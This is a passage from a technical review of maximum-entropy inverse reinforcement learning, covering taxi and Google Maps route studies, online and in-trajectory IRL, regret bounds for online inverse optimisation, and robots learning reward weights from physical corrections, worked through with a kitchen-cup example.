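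The error can be serious. Snoswell and colleagues compared the methods on FrozenLake, a standard 16-cell test problem in which the agent often slips, using 50 demonstrations and repeating the experiment 50 times. They planned with each learned reward and measured how much value the plan lost under the true reward. The average loss was 55.2 with exact passes, 634.0 with the 2008 passes and 596.7 with the 2010 version. Even with exact passes, the formula overestimates the chance of lucky throws, so the robot still needs the soft Bellman equations to correct this.

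### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method for a dataset that was large for 2008. It contained satellite positions from the 25 drivers' taxis, collected over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. After matching the positions to roads and splitting the record wherever a taxi stopped, they had about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for fitting and the rest for testing. The larger share usually goes to fitting, but this model had only 22 weights to fit.

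Given the start and destination of each test trip, MaxEnt predicted 78.8% of the route distance, slightly more than the action-based model's 77.3%. Some of the gap came from how the action-based model selected a route. It reached 77.7% when Ziebart and colleagues instead used the route that scored best under its learned weights. Maximum margin planning, which looks for weights that make the driver's route score better than every alternative by a margin, reached 75.3%. The 78.8% is a share of distance, not of trips, although Rawat and Rust describe MaxEnt as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths.

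The fitted model could also predict a taxi's destination. The score for each possible destination is the backward-pass total from the taxi's present position, divided by the total from its starting point and multiplied by how common that destination is. If the taxi drives west, the ratio becomes very small for destinations in the east, because few good routes to them begin in that direction. A household robot could use the same calculation to predict which shelf a person is walking towards.

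Ziebart and colleagues called their single set of weights the drivers' "collective utility function" and suggested that a system could personalise its recommendations by observing one user.

Snoswell and colleagues ran a similar study on taxis in Porto, with 14 features and a network of 292,604 road segments. They filtered more than 1.7 million recorded trips down to 19,359. Fitting a model took about eight hours on a 24-core workstation. The model predicted routes better than always choosing the shortest one when it used exact passes, but with the 2008 passes it matched roughly a tenth as much of the distance and did about as badly as a model with random weights. The Pittsburgh results may not have this flaw, because Ziebart and colleagues fitted those weights over a limited set of reasonable routes.

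### How quickly the error shrinks

Ten cups left the weights very uncertain. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows how fast the error shrinks with more demonstrations when the reward is linear. It compares the fitted weights with θ⋆, the best weights that unlimited demonstrations would give. One measure of error is the excess Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much further the fitted model's predictions are from the person's behaviour than those of θ⋆. The other is the squared error in the weights, measured in a particular norm. Both fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning fell only as 1/√n, so halving the bound took four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

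For a model like the cup's, with d weights and a demonstrator who follows the formula, the average excess divergence is about d/(2n) when n is large. After 100 cups it would be about 0.01, which makes the person's choices about 1% less probable than under the best weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights when the person follows the model and actions have definite results. Their guarantee assumes bounded features and weights, independent demonstrations and a large enough n. Their results are purely theoretical, and they leave it to others to test how well the results carry over to practical problems.

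The 1/n rate holds even if the person does not follow the model, but θ⋆ may then describe their preferences poorly. In the kitchen example, the person can reach the lower shelf by walking round either side of the table in the middle. If they have never considered going round the right and always go left, the model still includes both walks and gives them equal probability. Matching six, three and one cups in ten then requires 2 exp(θ₁) = 6 and exp(θ₂) = 3, so both weights are 1.10. These weights imply that the person likes the two shelves equally, because in the model the two routes account for part of the lower shelf's popularity. More cups bring the robot's estimate closer to these wrong weights. The predictions also remain wrong, since the model gives each left-hand walk half the probability it should have.

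The norm in the theorem matters too. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and an error e in the weights has a squared size of eᵀHe. For the ten cups,

H = [0.24, −0.18; −0.18, 0.21]

Overestimating both weights by 1 gives a squared error of 0.09, while overestimating one and underestimating the other by 1 gives 0.81. The first mistake leaves the split between the shelves unchanged and affects only how often the cup stays on the counter, which is rare. A small error in this norm can therefore leave the robot quite unsure how much the person minds a cup on the counter. This could matter if the robot had to interrupt the person to reach a shelf.

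Some errors in the weights have zero size in this norm. If the designer adds a third feature for the counter, weights of (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) predict the same behaviour, so observing more cups cannot distinguish them. The same problem arises with a feature that never varies. If all three places are out of a child's reach, the demonstrations give no information about the weight on "within a child's reach", though that weight would matter in a house with lower shelves. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that every change in the weights affects behaviour, and note that the analysis otherwise applies only to the differences that do.

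Their theorem concerns min-max IRL, which chooses the reward that minimizes the demonstrator's shortfall from the best achievable total, including the entropy bonus. When the result of each action is certain, its loss is the negative log-likelihood, so it gives the same weights as maximum likelihood. When results are partly random, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two approaches are exactly equivalent only with unlimited data, although Rawat and Rust describe them as equivalent.

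Suppose carrying a cup to the upper shelf breaks it one time in ten, but the person happens to break three in ten. Min-max IRL matches the observed counts, so it treats the extra breakages as evidence about what the person wants. Maximum likelihood scores only the person's choices, given a known risk of breakage, so it doesn't treat the bad luck as a preference. But when outcomes are random, its objective is generally no longer concave, so gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum. Min-max IRL avoids that problem but uses its data less efficiently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both as accurate as possible and practical to compute.

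### Hidden layers and millions of weights

A fast fit is of little use if the features cannot express what the person wants. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. The two passes stay the same. For each state, the algorithm subtracts the expected visits from the observed ones and passes the difference back through the network to adjust its weights. A network with a single layer gives the original linear method. With hidden layers, the likelihood is no longer concave in the weights, so the fit can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one.

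Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the network on artificial grids. On one grid, each cell was red or blue, and the reward was positive if exactly four cells in the surrounding block of nine were blue, and negative if exactly five were. No weighted sum of the nine colours can express this rule. The network recovered the reward accurately, but the linear version failed. A designer who knew the rule could have fixed the linear version by adding the features "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue", so the network is useful when nobody knows which features to add.

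Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, compared linear and deep rewards on real routes. Their road graph had about 200 million states, and they trained on 110 million trips. Because fitting the whole world was so expensive, they first compared models in nine metropolitan areas. With MaxEnt training, the share of driving routes that each model predicted exactly was:

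| Reward | Number of weights worldwide | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.2% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 45.4% |
| One weight per road segment | 360 million | 49.2% |
| Network plus one weight per segment | 360 million | 50.1% |

The hidden layers improved on the linear model by only 0.2 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from giving every road segment its own weight. That reward has many weights, but it is still a weighted sum with no hidden layers.

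The network's benefit is clearer in the probabilities. The average log probability of the driver's actual route was −4.44 for the linear model and −3.73 for the network, so the network typically made that route twice as probable. The model with one weight per segment averaged −26.75, even though it predicted the right route more often than either of the others, so it would be a poor choice for a robot that needs reliable probabilities. Combining that model with the network raised the average to −2.89.

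Barnes and colleagues' published improvement of 16–24% is relative to the hand-tuned baseline. They obtained it with their own variant, which considers all routes for the first few steps and then assumes the best one. The 16% is for driving, where exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% worldwide. The 24% is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and comes from the nine test areas because worldwide data were not available.

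The fit had two problems that also appear in the small examples. First, its loss jumped when rewards came close to zero, because the sum over ever-longer routes then becomes infinite. In the pacing example, this happens when the reward per step rises above −0.69. Second, without regularisation, the weight of a segment that no driver used would go to minus infinity, as the unused shelf's weight does. Barnes and colleagues regularised the fit with an ℓ1 penalty on the segment weights.

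Not all of those weights describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model corrected for this by learning a large positive weight for that segment, which is useful only on that road. By contrast, a weight for "lower shelf" can be reused in another kitchen, and ten cups are enough for a rough first estimate of it.

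## Learning from scratch, one demonstration at a time

A robot that has just met someone does not have ten cups to fit. It can start from θ = 0 and change the weights after each demonstration. The change is the gradient from the offline fit, computed for the newest demonstration ζ alone:

θ ← θ + η (f(ζ) − Σ P(ζ′) f(ζ′))

Here η is the step size. The robot predicts, watches, and then moves θ towards the observed counts and away from the expected ones.

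### The first few cups

At θ = 0 the robot gives each of the three places a probability of one third, so it expects counts of (0.33, 0.33). The person puts the first cup on the lower shelf, which has counts of (1, 0). With a step size of 1, the new weights are (0.67, −0.33). For the second cup, the robot then predicts the lower shelf with 53% probability, the upper shelf with 20% and the counter with 27%.

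The upper shelf is now less likely than the counter, although the person has not chosen between them. This is because the update could lower the upper shelf's weight but not the counter's, since the counter has no weight of its own. With a third feature for the counter, the same step would give the demonstrated location 58% and the other two 21% each. The choice between these two sets of features changes the predictions after a single gradient step, but not after a full offline fit.

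The order of the cups matters too. If the second cup goes on the upper shelf, the weights become (0.14, 0.47), and the robot predicts the upper shelf 43% of the time and the lower shelf 31%. If the order of the two cups were reversed, these percentages would swap. An offline fit would treat the two shelves equally in either order.

A smaller step size reduces this effect but slows learning. If a person uses the three places 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, then near the right weights, a step size of 1 halves the remaining error in the slowest direction about every 15 cups. However, each weight keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7. With a step size of 0.1, the fluctuation falls to about 0.2, but halving the error takes about 150 cups. Many algorithms therefore start with large steps and shrink them.

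Published versions of the rule differ in sign, partly because some learn a cost instead of a reward, and they can also contain errors. *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rhinehart and Kitani, 2016) describes the correct update in its text, but its printed algorithm swaps the symbols for observed and expected counts and keeps the minus sign. A robot following the printed algorithm would lower its prediction for the lower shelf from 33% to 18% after seeing a cup placed there.

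### Forecasting from a head-mounted camera

Rhinehart and Kitani believed theirs was the first online algorithm for MaxEnt IRL on streaming data. Their system, DARKO, uses video from a camera on a person's hat to predict where the person is going. It starts without a map, a list of states or a list of goals, and builds all three as the video arrives.

A state in DARKO consists of the person's position, the objects they are holding, and the type of room where they last stopped. The position comes from software that maps the surroundings and locates the camera in the map, and an image classifier detects when the person picks something up or puts it down. Whenever the person stops walking, DARKO records the place as a goal and treats everything since the previous stop as one demonstration. It then solves the soft Bellman equations for the states found so far and takes one gradient step. If the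 new θ is longer than a fixed limit B, a projection step scales it down to length B. This keeps the weight of an option the person never uses from drifting towards minus infinity.

DARKO predicts which known goal the person is heading for, using the same calculation that Ziebart and colleagues used to predict taxi destinations. In one recording, it gave the bedroom and the kitchen roughly equal probabilities until the person picked up a mug, then gave the kitchen a much higher one.

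The test data came from two homes, two offices and a laboratory, and included about 200 activities. Rhinehart and Kitani measured the average probability that each method gave to the true goal. The other methods were logistic regression, a recurrent neural network and a margin-based event detector, all of which also updated after every demonstration.

| Place | DARKO, automatic detection | Best other method | DARKO, hand-labelled | Best other method |
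|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 0.524 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.648 |
| Home 2 | 0.378 | 0.299 | 0.683 | 0.563 |
| Office 1 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| Office 2 | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.666 | 0.657 |
| Laboratory | 0.473 | 0.455 | 0.880 | 0.774 |

DARKO scored highest in every location, though its lead in the second office was very small. Better perception helped much more than a better learning method. Replacing the automatic detection of goals and actions with hand labels raised DARKO's score by 0.27 on average, whereas with automatic detection, DARKO led the best other method by an average of about 0.05. The stop detector's accuracy ranged from 62% to 73%, so many of the demonstrations began or ended in the wrong place. The participants also followed scripts they had helped write, such as fetching a snack and a plate from the kitchen and eating at the dining table. Unscripted days would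 probably be harder to predict.

### What vanishing regret promises

Rhinehart and Kitani also proved a bound on DARKO's regret. The loss for one demonstration is the negative log probability of the person's actions, averaged over the steps. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single θ, chosen after seeing all the demonstrations. For t demonstrations and d features,

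regret ≤ 2B√(2td)

The proof starts from a standard result that the regret of online gradient descent is at most B²/(2η) plus η times the sum of the squared gradients. If every feature count lies between 0 and 1, a squared gradient is at most 4d, so the regret is at most B²/(2η) + 4ηtd. The step size η = B/(2√(2td)) minimizes this expression, and substituting it gives the bound. On a long walk, the counts stay below 1 only if they are averaged over the steps instead of summed.

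Since the bound grows with √t, the average regret per demonstration shrinks towards zero. Rhinehart and Kitani checked this by fitting an offline model to each complete record, and the average regret approached zero in all five places.

The bound holds however the person chooses. Even if they are careless, inconsistent or trying to mislead the robot, the robot's predictions will end up nearly as good, on average, as those of the best fixed weights. But the bound can take a long time to become useful. In the cup example, with d = 2 and B = 3, it allows an average regret of 12/√t. If the person uses the three places 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a robot that always gave each place a probability of one third would have a regret of only 0.20 per cup. The bound falls below that after about 3,600 cups. In practice the robot would learn much faster, because the bound covers the worst case.

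Low regret also doesn't show that the weights are right. If the best fixed weights predict badly, the learner may too. Suppose someone puts 50 cups on the lower shelf, then hurts their knee and puts the next 50 on the upper shelf. The best single θ gives each shelf a probability of about one half for every cup. A robot that predicted the same probabilities would have almost no regret, even though a robot that adapted to the change could have predicted nearly every cup.

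The gradient rule can follow such a change if its steps stay large. With a step size of 1, ten cups on the lower shelf raise the prediction for that shelf to 91%. After three more cups, all on the upper shelf, the robot predicts the upper shelf 61% of the time and the lower one 24%. An offline fit to all 13 cups would still predict the lower shelf 77% of the time. But large steps also make the robot overreact to exceptions. If a guest had put the first of those three cups on the upper shelf, that cup alone would still have lowered the prediction for the lower shelf from 91% to 73%. The step size in the proof shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, so a robot tuned for the best regret bound over a long period would be slow to adapt to the injured knee.

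### Carrying the counts forward

*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) divides online learning into sessions. Each session takes the previous reward estimate and the demonstrations since the last session, and returns a new estimate. DARKO fits this description, with one demonstration per session.

Their own method does more work in each session than a single gradient step. Since an offline fit uses only the average feature counts, the learner can keep that average and the number of demonstrations behind it, and discard everything else. When n′ new demonstrations with average f′ arrive, the combined average is

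f̃ ← (n f̃ + n′ f′) / (n + n′)

and the session refits the weights to it, starting from the old ones. After the ten cups of the earlier example, the robot stores the counts (0.6, 0.3) and the number 10. If the next two cups go on the upper shelf, the counts become (0.5, 0.42) and the weights (1.79, 1.61), exactly as if it had refitted to all twelve cups. One odd cup has little effect once the record is long, but the cups from before the knee injury count as much as those after it.

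The method also handles demonstrations that the learner sees only in part. It fills each gap with every possible continuation, weighted by its probability under the current θ, then refits θ and repeats until the weights stop changing. If a cupboard door hides which shelf the person used, a robot with weights of (ln 6, ln 3) records two-thirds of a cup on the lower shelf and one-third on the upper. The summary is then no longer exact, because the stored counts include guesses made with earlier weights that later sessions do not revise.

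Arora and colleagues prove that, once the record is much longer than a session, a new session never lowers the likelihood. For a learner that sees the demonstrations in full, they also bound the probability that the log-likelihood of the learned weights is more than ε below that of the true weights. The bound is very loose. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 350,000 demonstrations.

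Arora and colleagues tested the method in a simulation in which a robot watches two guards patrol a hallway and then tries to reach a particular cell unseen. The robot can see only part of the hallway, and each guard sees up to three cells ahead. The guards' reward has six yes-or-no features, such as whether an action moves the guard to a new cell. They compared it with a batch version of the method that processes the whole record at once, averaging results over 100 trials. The incremental version was slightly less accurate at first and then about equally accurate, and it learned up to four times faster.

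The speed mattered because the robot had limited time. When it could see the whole hallway, it reached the goal undetected in about 65% of runs with the incremental version, while the batch version never exceeded 40% at any level of visibility. The batch version ran out of time in more than half of its runs with low visibility, but in only 10% with full visibility. That 10% is too small to explain a gap of at least 25 percentage points, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that other factors contributed.

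### Learning before the demonstration ends

All these methods update the reward only after a complete demonstration. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) updates it after every action. In one of the paper's examples, a gunman is moving through a building and rescuers need to know his destination before he gets there.

When a person carries a cup from the counter to the cupboard, the walk suggests that they won't leave the cup on the counter, even though neither shelf feature has changed yet. The robot would miss this if it only compared what the person has done so far with what the model would have done in the same number of steps. That comparison treats the latest action as the end of the task, so it gives the robot no reason to change its weights.

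Liu and Zhu's method fills in the rest of the demonstration with the model's predictions and compares the result with a full course of action predicted from the start. For the cup, at θ = 0, the expected counts from the start are (0.33, 0.33). Once the person reaches the cupboard, they are (0.5, 0.5). The difference is (0.17, 0.17), so with a step size of 1 the weights on both shelves increase before the cup touches either, and the predicted chance that the next cup stays on the counter falls from 33% to 30%. To keep up with the person, Liu and Zhu estimate each set of expected counts from a single simulated run and update the predicted policy and the reward only once per observed action.

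One unfinished demonstration contains little information, so they add a penalty that keeps θ close to starting weights learned from related tasks. They prove that if the true and learned rewards are both linear, regret over T actions grows no faster than log T. The proof also assumes that the effect of the starting state fades exponentially fast. For other rewards, they bound local regret, a weaker quantity that measures how far the weights are from a point where the average loss is flat.

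The logarithmic bound is weaker than its slow growth suggests, because the loss at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, so later actions count less. With γ = 0.99, the 500th action has less than 1% of the weight of the first. Even a robot that never changed its weights would have a finite total loss, as long as it never gave the person's actions probabilities close to zero.

The experiments are stronger evidence for the method. In one set, the learner had to infer the target speed of simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it came close to the demonstrator's performance after 400 of the 1,000 steps. Without the related tasks it needed more than 900, and the obvious approach failed even after all 1,000. In a simulated stock market with real prices from 2021, the learner matched an investor's performance by day 140 of 252. In the simulated building, it reached the gunman's destination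 in every run after seeing 80 of his 140 steps. The demonstrators were all programs whose rewards or destinations the experimenters had set, so the results don't show how quickly the method would learn a person's preferences.

### A streaming update for neural rewards

With a neural network as the reward, the robot usually has to estimate Z from simulated courses of action, because it can't add up every possibility. The logarithm of that estimate doesn't split into one term per demonstration, so the estimate is awkward to update as each demonstration arrives. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logarithm with an upper bound that does split. Each term is the cost of something the demonstrator did minus the cost of something the current model generated. The algorithm takes one Newton-like step per observation. A matrix P, which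 accumulates information about the curvature of the loss, sets the step size in each direction. Engineers use a similar scheme, the extended Kalman filter, to track moving objects.

When the reward is a weighted sum, its second derivatives are zero, so the method gains nothing from curvature and the matrix P acts only as a step size. Each update adds the demonstrated counts and subtracts those of one simulated course of action, which is a noisier version of the rule used for the cups. The step size also grows, because the algorithm adds a small constant to P at each update. With Ghanem and colleagues' settings, it would double after 100 observations.

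For neural rewards, they compared the method with established methods they had adapted to learn from one observation at a time. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, their method scored 0.99 on a scale where the demonstrator scores 1, and the best adapted method scored 0.84. On HalfCheetah, the scores were 0.49 and 0.14. Three of the other methods had scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on CartPole when trained in batches, but did worse when they learned from one observation at a time.

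These scores are averaged over all of training, so they depend on how fast a method learns as well as on its final result. Ghanem and colleagues also replayed a single demonstration for many episodes, whereas a person puts away each cup only once. They kept their networks small, with two layers of 16 units for these tasks, because the curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights.

### When the person always chooses the best option

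A separate line of research, online inverse linear optimisation, drops the randomness from the model of the person. In each round the learner sees a set of options, each described by d features, and recommends one. The person then picks the option with the highest value of w · x, where x lists an option's features and w holds the person's weights, which never change. Regret is the total value lost by the recommendations:

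regret = Σ w · (xₜ − x̂ₜ)

Here xₜ is the person's choice in round t and x̂ₜ is the learner's recommendation. This regret measures how much the person would lose by accepting the learner's recommendations, whereas DARKO's regret measured how well the learner predicted the person.

A simple learner recommends the best option under its current θ and then adds xₜ − x̂ₜ to θ. This is the gradient rule with the features of the recommended option in place of the expected counts. If the robot first recommends the counter and the person uses the lower shelf, θ becomes (1, 0). The robot then recommends the lower shelf, which matches the person's choice, so its weights stop changing. MaxEnt would keep raising the lower shelf's weight with every cup. When the lower shelf fills up, the robot has no preference between the upper shelf and the counter, so it may guess wrong once before it learns.

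In 2017, Bärmann and colleagues showed that a gradient rule of this kind has regret of order √T after T rounds. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to d ln T with an algorithm whose work per round does not grow with T. The algorithm uses an online Newton step, which adjusts each update for the directions in which the learner has already received feedback. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) simplified the update by removing the step that keeps the weights within a fixed region.

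These bounds still grow with the number of rounds, T, so a robot could keep losing value for as long as it worked. An earlier algorithm's bound did not depend on T but was exponential in the number of features, d. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) gave a fast algorithm whose regret is proportional to d, however long it runs. An AI system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result from a single prompt. The algorithm keeps a matrix H that records how much it has learned in each direction, and it takes shorter steps in directions it has learned more about. The proof tracks the trace of H^(−1/2), the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. The trace starts at d, cannot fall below zero, and drops in every update by at least a fixed multiple of the squared step length. The sum of the squared step lengths is therefore bounded,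 which limits the regret.

The same month, Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, lowered the order of the bound to √d. The full bound is 2²¹√d, or about three million for two features, and the algorithm has no known polynomial limit on its running time. In October, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, achieved less than 13√d in polynomial time. They modified Cai and colleagues' algorithm so that it undoes an old change to H once the weights have moved far from where it made that change. For the cup, the limit is about 18. The theorem requires w and every option's features to have length at most 1, so a single recommendation can lose at most 2, and the lifetime total is at most about nine times that.

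No algorithm can do better than order √d. Suppose the options in round i differ only in feature i, and a coin toss decided whether the person likes or dislikes that feature. Earlier rounds don't help, so any learner guesses wrong half the time. With weights of size 1/√d, the learner loses 1/√d per round on average, or √d over d rounds.

A learner with a finite total loss could still make infinitely many mistakes, because the loss from each one could keep shrinking. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) limits the number of mistakes by assuming that the person's choice always beats the alternatives by at least a fixed margin. The limit grows with the inverse square of the margin, so the learner could make many mistakes when two shelves are almost equally good.

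The options may change in any way from round to round, and the learner never needs to identify w. However, the bounds require that w stays fixed, that the value is exactly linear in known features, and that the person chooses well. Cai and colleagues relax the last condition slightly, requiring only that the person's choice be at least as good as the recommendation. Someone who leaves a cup on the counter after the robot has correctly recommended the lower shelf violates even this weaker condition. In an extreme example from Sakaue and colleagues, the person takes an action with no features every time, so the learner finds out nothing about w.

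Other results allow for some bad choices. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, study sets of options with a particular combinatorial structure, called M-convexity, and prove a regret bound of order (C + 1) d log d when C rounds have corrupted feedback. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, proved in November that for any sets of options the regret is at most of order

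√d + d^(1/4) √D

where D is the total value that the person loses by not choosing the best option. The algorithm does not need to know D in advance. The bound compares the recommendations with what the person actually chose, so a robot that meets it may still be well short of the best option.

A person who follows the MaxEnt model loses value at a steady rate. For example, one person's ten cups gave weights of (1.79, 1.10). With those weights scaled to length 1, each cup on the upper shelf loses 0.33 compared with the lower shelf, and each cup on the counter loses 0.85. The person puts 30% of cups on the upper shelf and 10% on the counter, so the average loss is 0.18 per cup. For this person, D therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, and the bound grows as √T, the same rate as the bound for DARKO.

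## Learning from corrections during the task

Once the robot starts putting cups away itself, the person can teach it without doing the task. They can wait until it does something they dislike and correct that. For example, if the arm is carrying a cup to the upper shelf, they can push the arm down towards the lower one.

Robots usually treat such a push as a disturbance. The most common scheme, impedance control, makes the arm behave as if springs tied it to its planned path. The arm yields to a push, then returns to the path, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong, which makes the push evidence about the reward. Their robot updates its reward weights during the push and replans the rest of the task.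 The same team of four added simulations and a second user study in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021).

### From a push to new weights

The person's reward is a weighted sum of features minus a penalty for their own effort:

r = θ · φ(x, u_R, u_H) − λ‖u_H‖²

Here x is the arm's position and velocity, u_R and u_H are the torques that the robot and the person apply to the arm, and λ is a positive constant. Only the person knows θ, so Bajcsy and colleagues treat it as a hidden part of the state, and each push as an observation of θ. This turns the task into a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the robot has to act on its beliefs about the state.

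The robot also needs a model of how pushes depend on θ. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the person is noisily rational, so better pushes are exponentially more likely:

P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ))

Q is the total reward if the robot behaves perfectly after the push, as in the older action-based models of route choice.

An exact solution would take far too long to compute, because the robot has to respond while the person is still holding it. Losey and colleagues note that recent solvers could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state. An arm with seven joints has a 14-dimensional state, not counting θ.

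In the first simplification, called QMDP, the robot plans as if it will learn θ at the next moment. This separates planning from learning, but the robot then never acts just to learn about θ. The robot also keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a full distribution. It plans the whole path ξ_R with the highest reward under that estimate and follows it with impedance control, so the person can still move the arm.

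A push acts on one point of the path, and moving that point alone would leave a sudden jump. The robot instead spreads the push along the path to estimate the one the person intended:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

U_H contains the push at the present moment and zeros at all other times. μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix A links each point to its neighbours. Suppose a path has three points between fixed ends, and the person pushes the middle one down by 10 cm. With the matrix from the 2021 paper, the other two points each move down by 5 cm.

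The robot can now apply the MaxEnt formula to whole paths, with a penalty for straying far from the plan:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) = exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) / Z(θ)

Φ(ξ) stands for the feature counts of a path. Z(θ) again covers every possible path, so it is too expensive to compute. Laplace's method approximates such an integral by fitting a bell curve around the peak of the integrand. Bajcsy and colleagues place the peak at the planned path and treat the curve's width as constant, which makes Z(θ) proportional to exp(θ · Φ(ξ_R)). Up to a constant factor,

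P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ≈ exp(θ · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The planned path is the best one only for the robot's current estimate, so the approximation gets worse for values of θ further away.

The logarithm of this expression is linear in θ, so on its own it would push the weights to infinity. A bell-shaped prior with variance α, centred on the starting weights θ₀, prevents this. If the pushes are independent given θ, the most probable weights maximise

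Σ θ · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2α)

where the sum runs over all pushes so far. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ₀ plus α times the sum of the feature differences. The robot can add these one at a time:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

The prior's variance becomes the step size, so a tighter prior around the starting weights means smaller steps. The penalty for effort drops out because it doesn't depend on θ. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, criticise the assumption that corrections are independent, because a person often needs several connected corrections to fix one task.

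Since the weights apply to the whole path, a push can also change parts the person hasn't touched. A robot pushed away from one obstacle will keep further from the next one too. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot learned to carry coffee around a laptop after four corrections, while a robot that adopted each intended path as its new plan needed more.

### What the shortcut changes

The exact gradient for this model is the intended path's feature counts minus the expected counts. The correction rule replaces the expected counts with those of the single planned path. In the cup example, suppose the robot has weights (0.5, 1) and heads for the upper shelf, and the person redirects it to the lower one. The lower path's features minus the upper path's are (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), so with α = 1 the new weights are (1.5, 0). The robot takes the next cup to the lower shelf, and the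 person does not correct it.

| What happens | Weights before | Correction rule adds | Full MaxEnt gradient adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot heads for the upper shelf, person redirects it to the lower | (0.5, 1) | (1, −1) | (0.69, −0.51) |
| Robot uses the lower shelf, person accepts | (1.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.31, −0.15) |

The last column leaves out the effort penalty and counts the accepted cup as a demonstration. As in online inverse linear optimisation, the weights stop changing once the plan is right, even though the MaxEnt model still gives the lower shelf a probability of only 69%. The size of the weights therefore no longer measures how consistently the person chooses.

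The rule matches two older methods, the preference perceptron and an online version of maximum margin planning with the margin removed. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, derive it from the weaker assumption that the corrected path is better than the robot's plan. A push in roughly the right direction is therefore enough, even if it doesn't show the best path.

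The rule works poorly for someone whose choices vary. Suppose a person wants two cups in three on the lower shelf and the rest on the upper, and corrects every mismatch. With the weights in the table, the robot switches shelves after each correction, so it always plans to use the shelf the person wanted last time. It is wrong for 44% of cups, while a robot that always used the lower shelf would be wrong for 33%. A smaller α delays this behaviour but doesn't prevent it. In practice, the person may not correct a small mismatch, and then the robot doesn't switch.

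Losey and colleagues used a simulation with one unknown weight, either 0 or 1, to measure how much their approximations hurt performance. A slower QMDP learner that kept a full distribution over the two values had a normalised regret of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the correction rule. The difference is small, but this was about the easiest case possible.

### Can people teach a robot by pushing it?

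Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-jointed robot arm. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, and participants had to correct a different fault in each: tilting the cup, holding it too high above the table, or passing it over a laptop. Each participant tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with an impedance-controlled robot that did not learn from their pushes. The order varied between participants.

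With the learning robot, participants pushed with less total force (F(1, 116) = 86.29) and for less time (F = 75.52). The robot's path also kept the relevant feature closer to its ideal value (F = 21.85). F compares the difference between the two robots with the unexplained variation, and all three differences had p < 0.0001. The analysis appears to count the 120 runs as separate observations, though they came from only ten people, so these p-values probably overstate the certainty.

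Participants also rated both robots on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better:

| Rating | Impedance | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences were significant even with only ten people in the analysis, but the last two were not. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

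These results show that people can communicate a known objective to the robot by pushing it, but not that the robot can learn what someone privately prefers, because the experimenters chose the objective and showed participants the ideal path beforehand. The robot already had the right features and had to learn only one weight in each task. The study compared it only with a robot that could not learn, so we can't tell whether another learning rule would have done better.

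### Corrections that change too much

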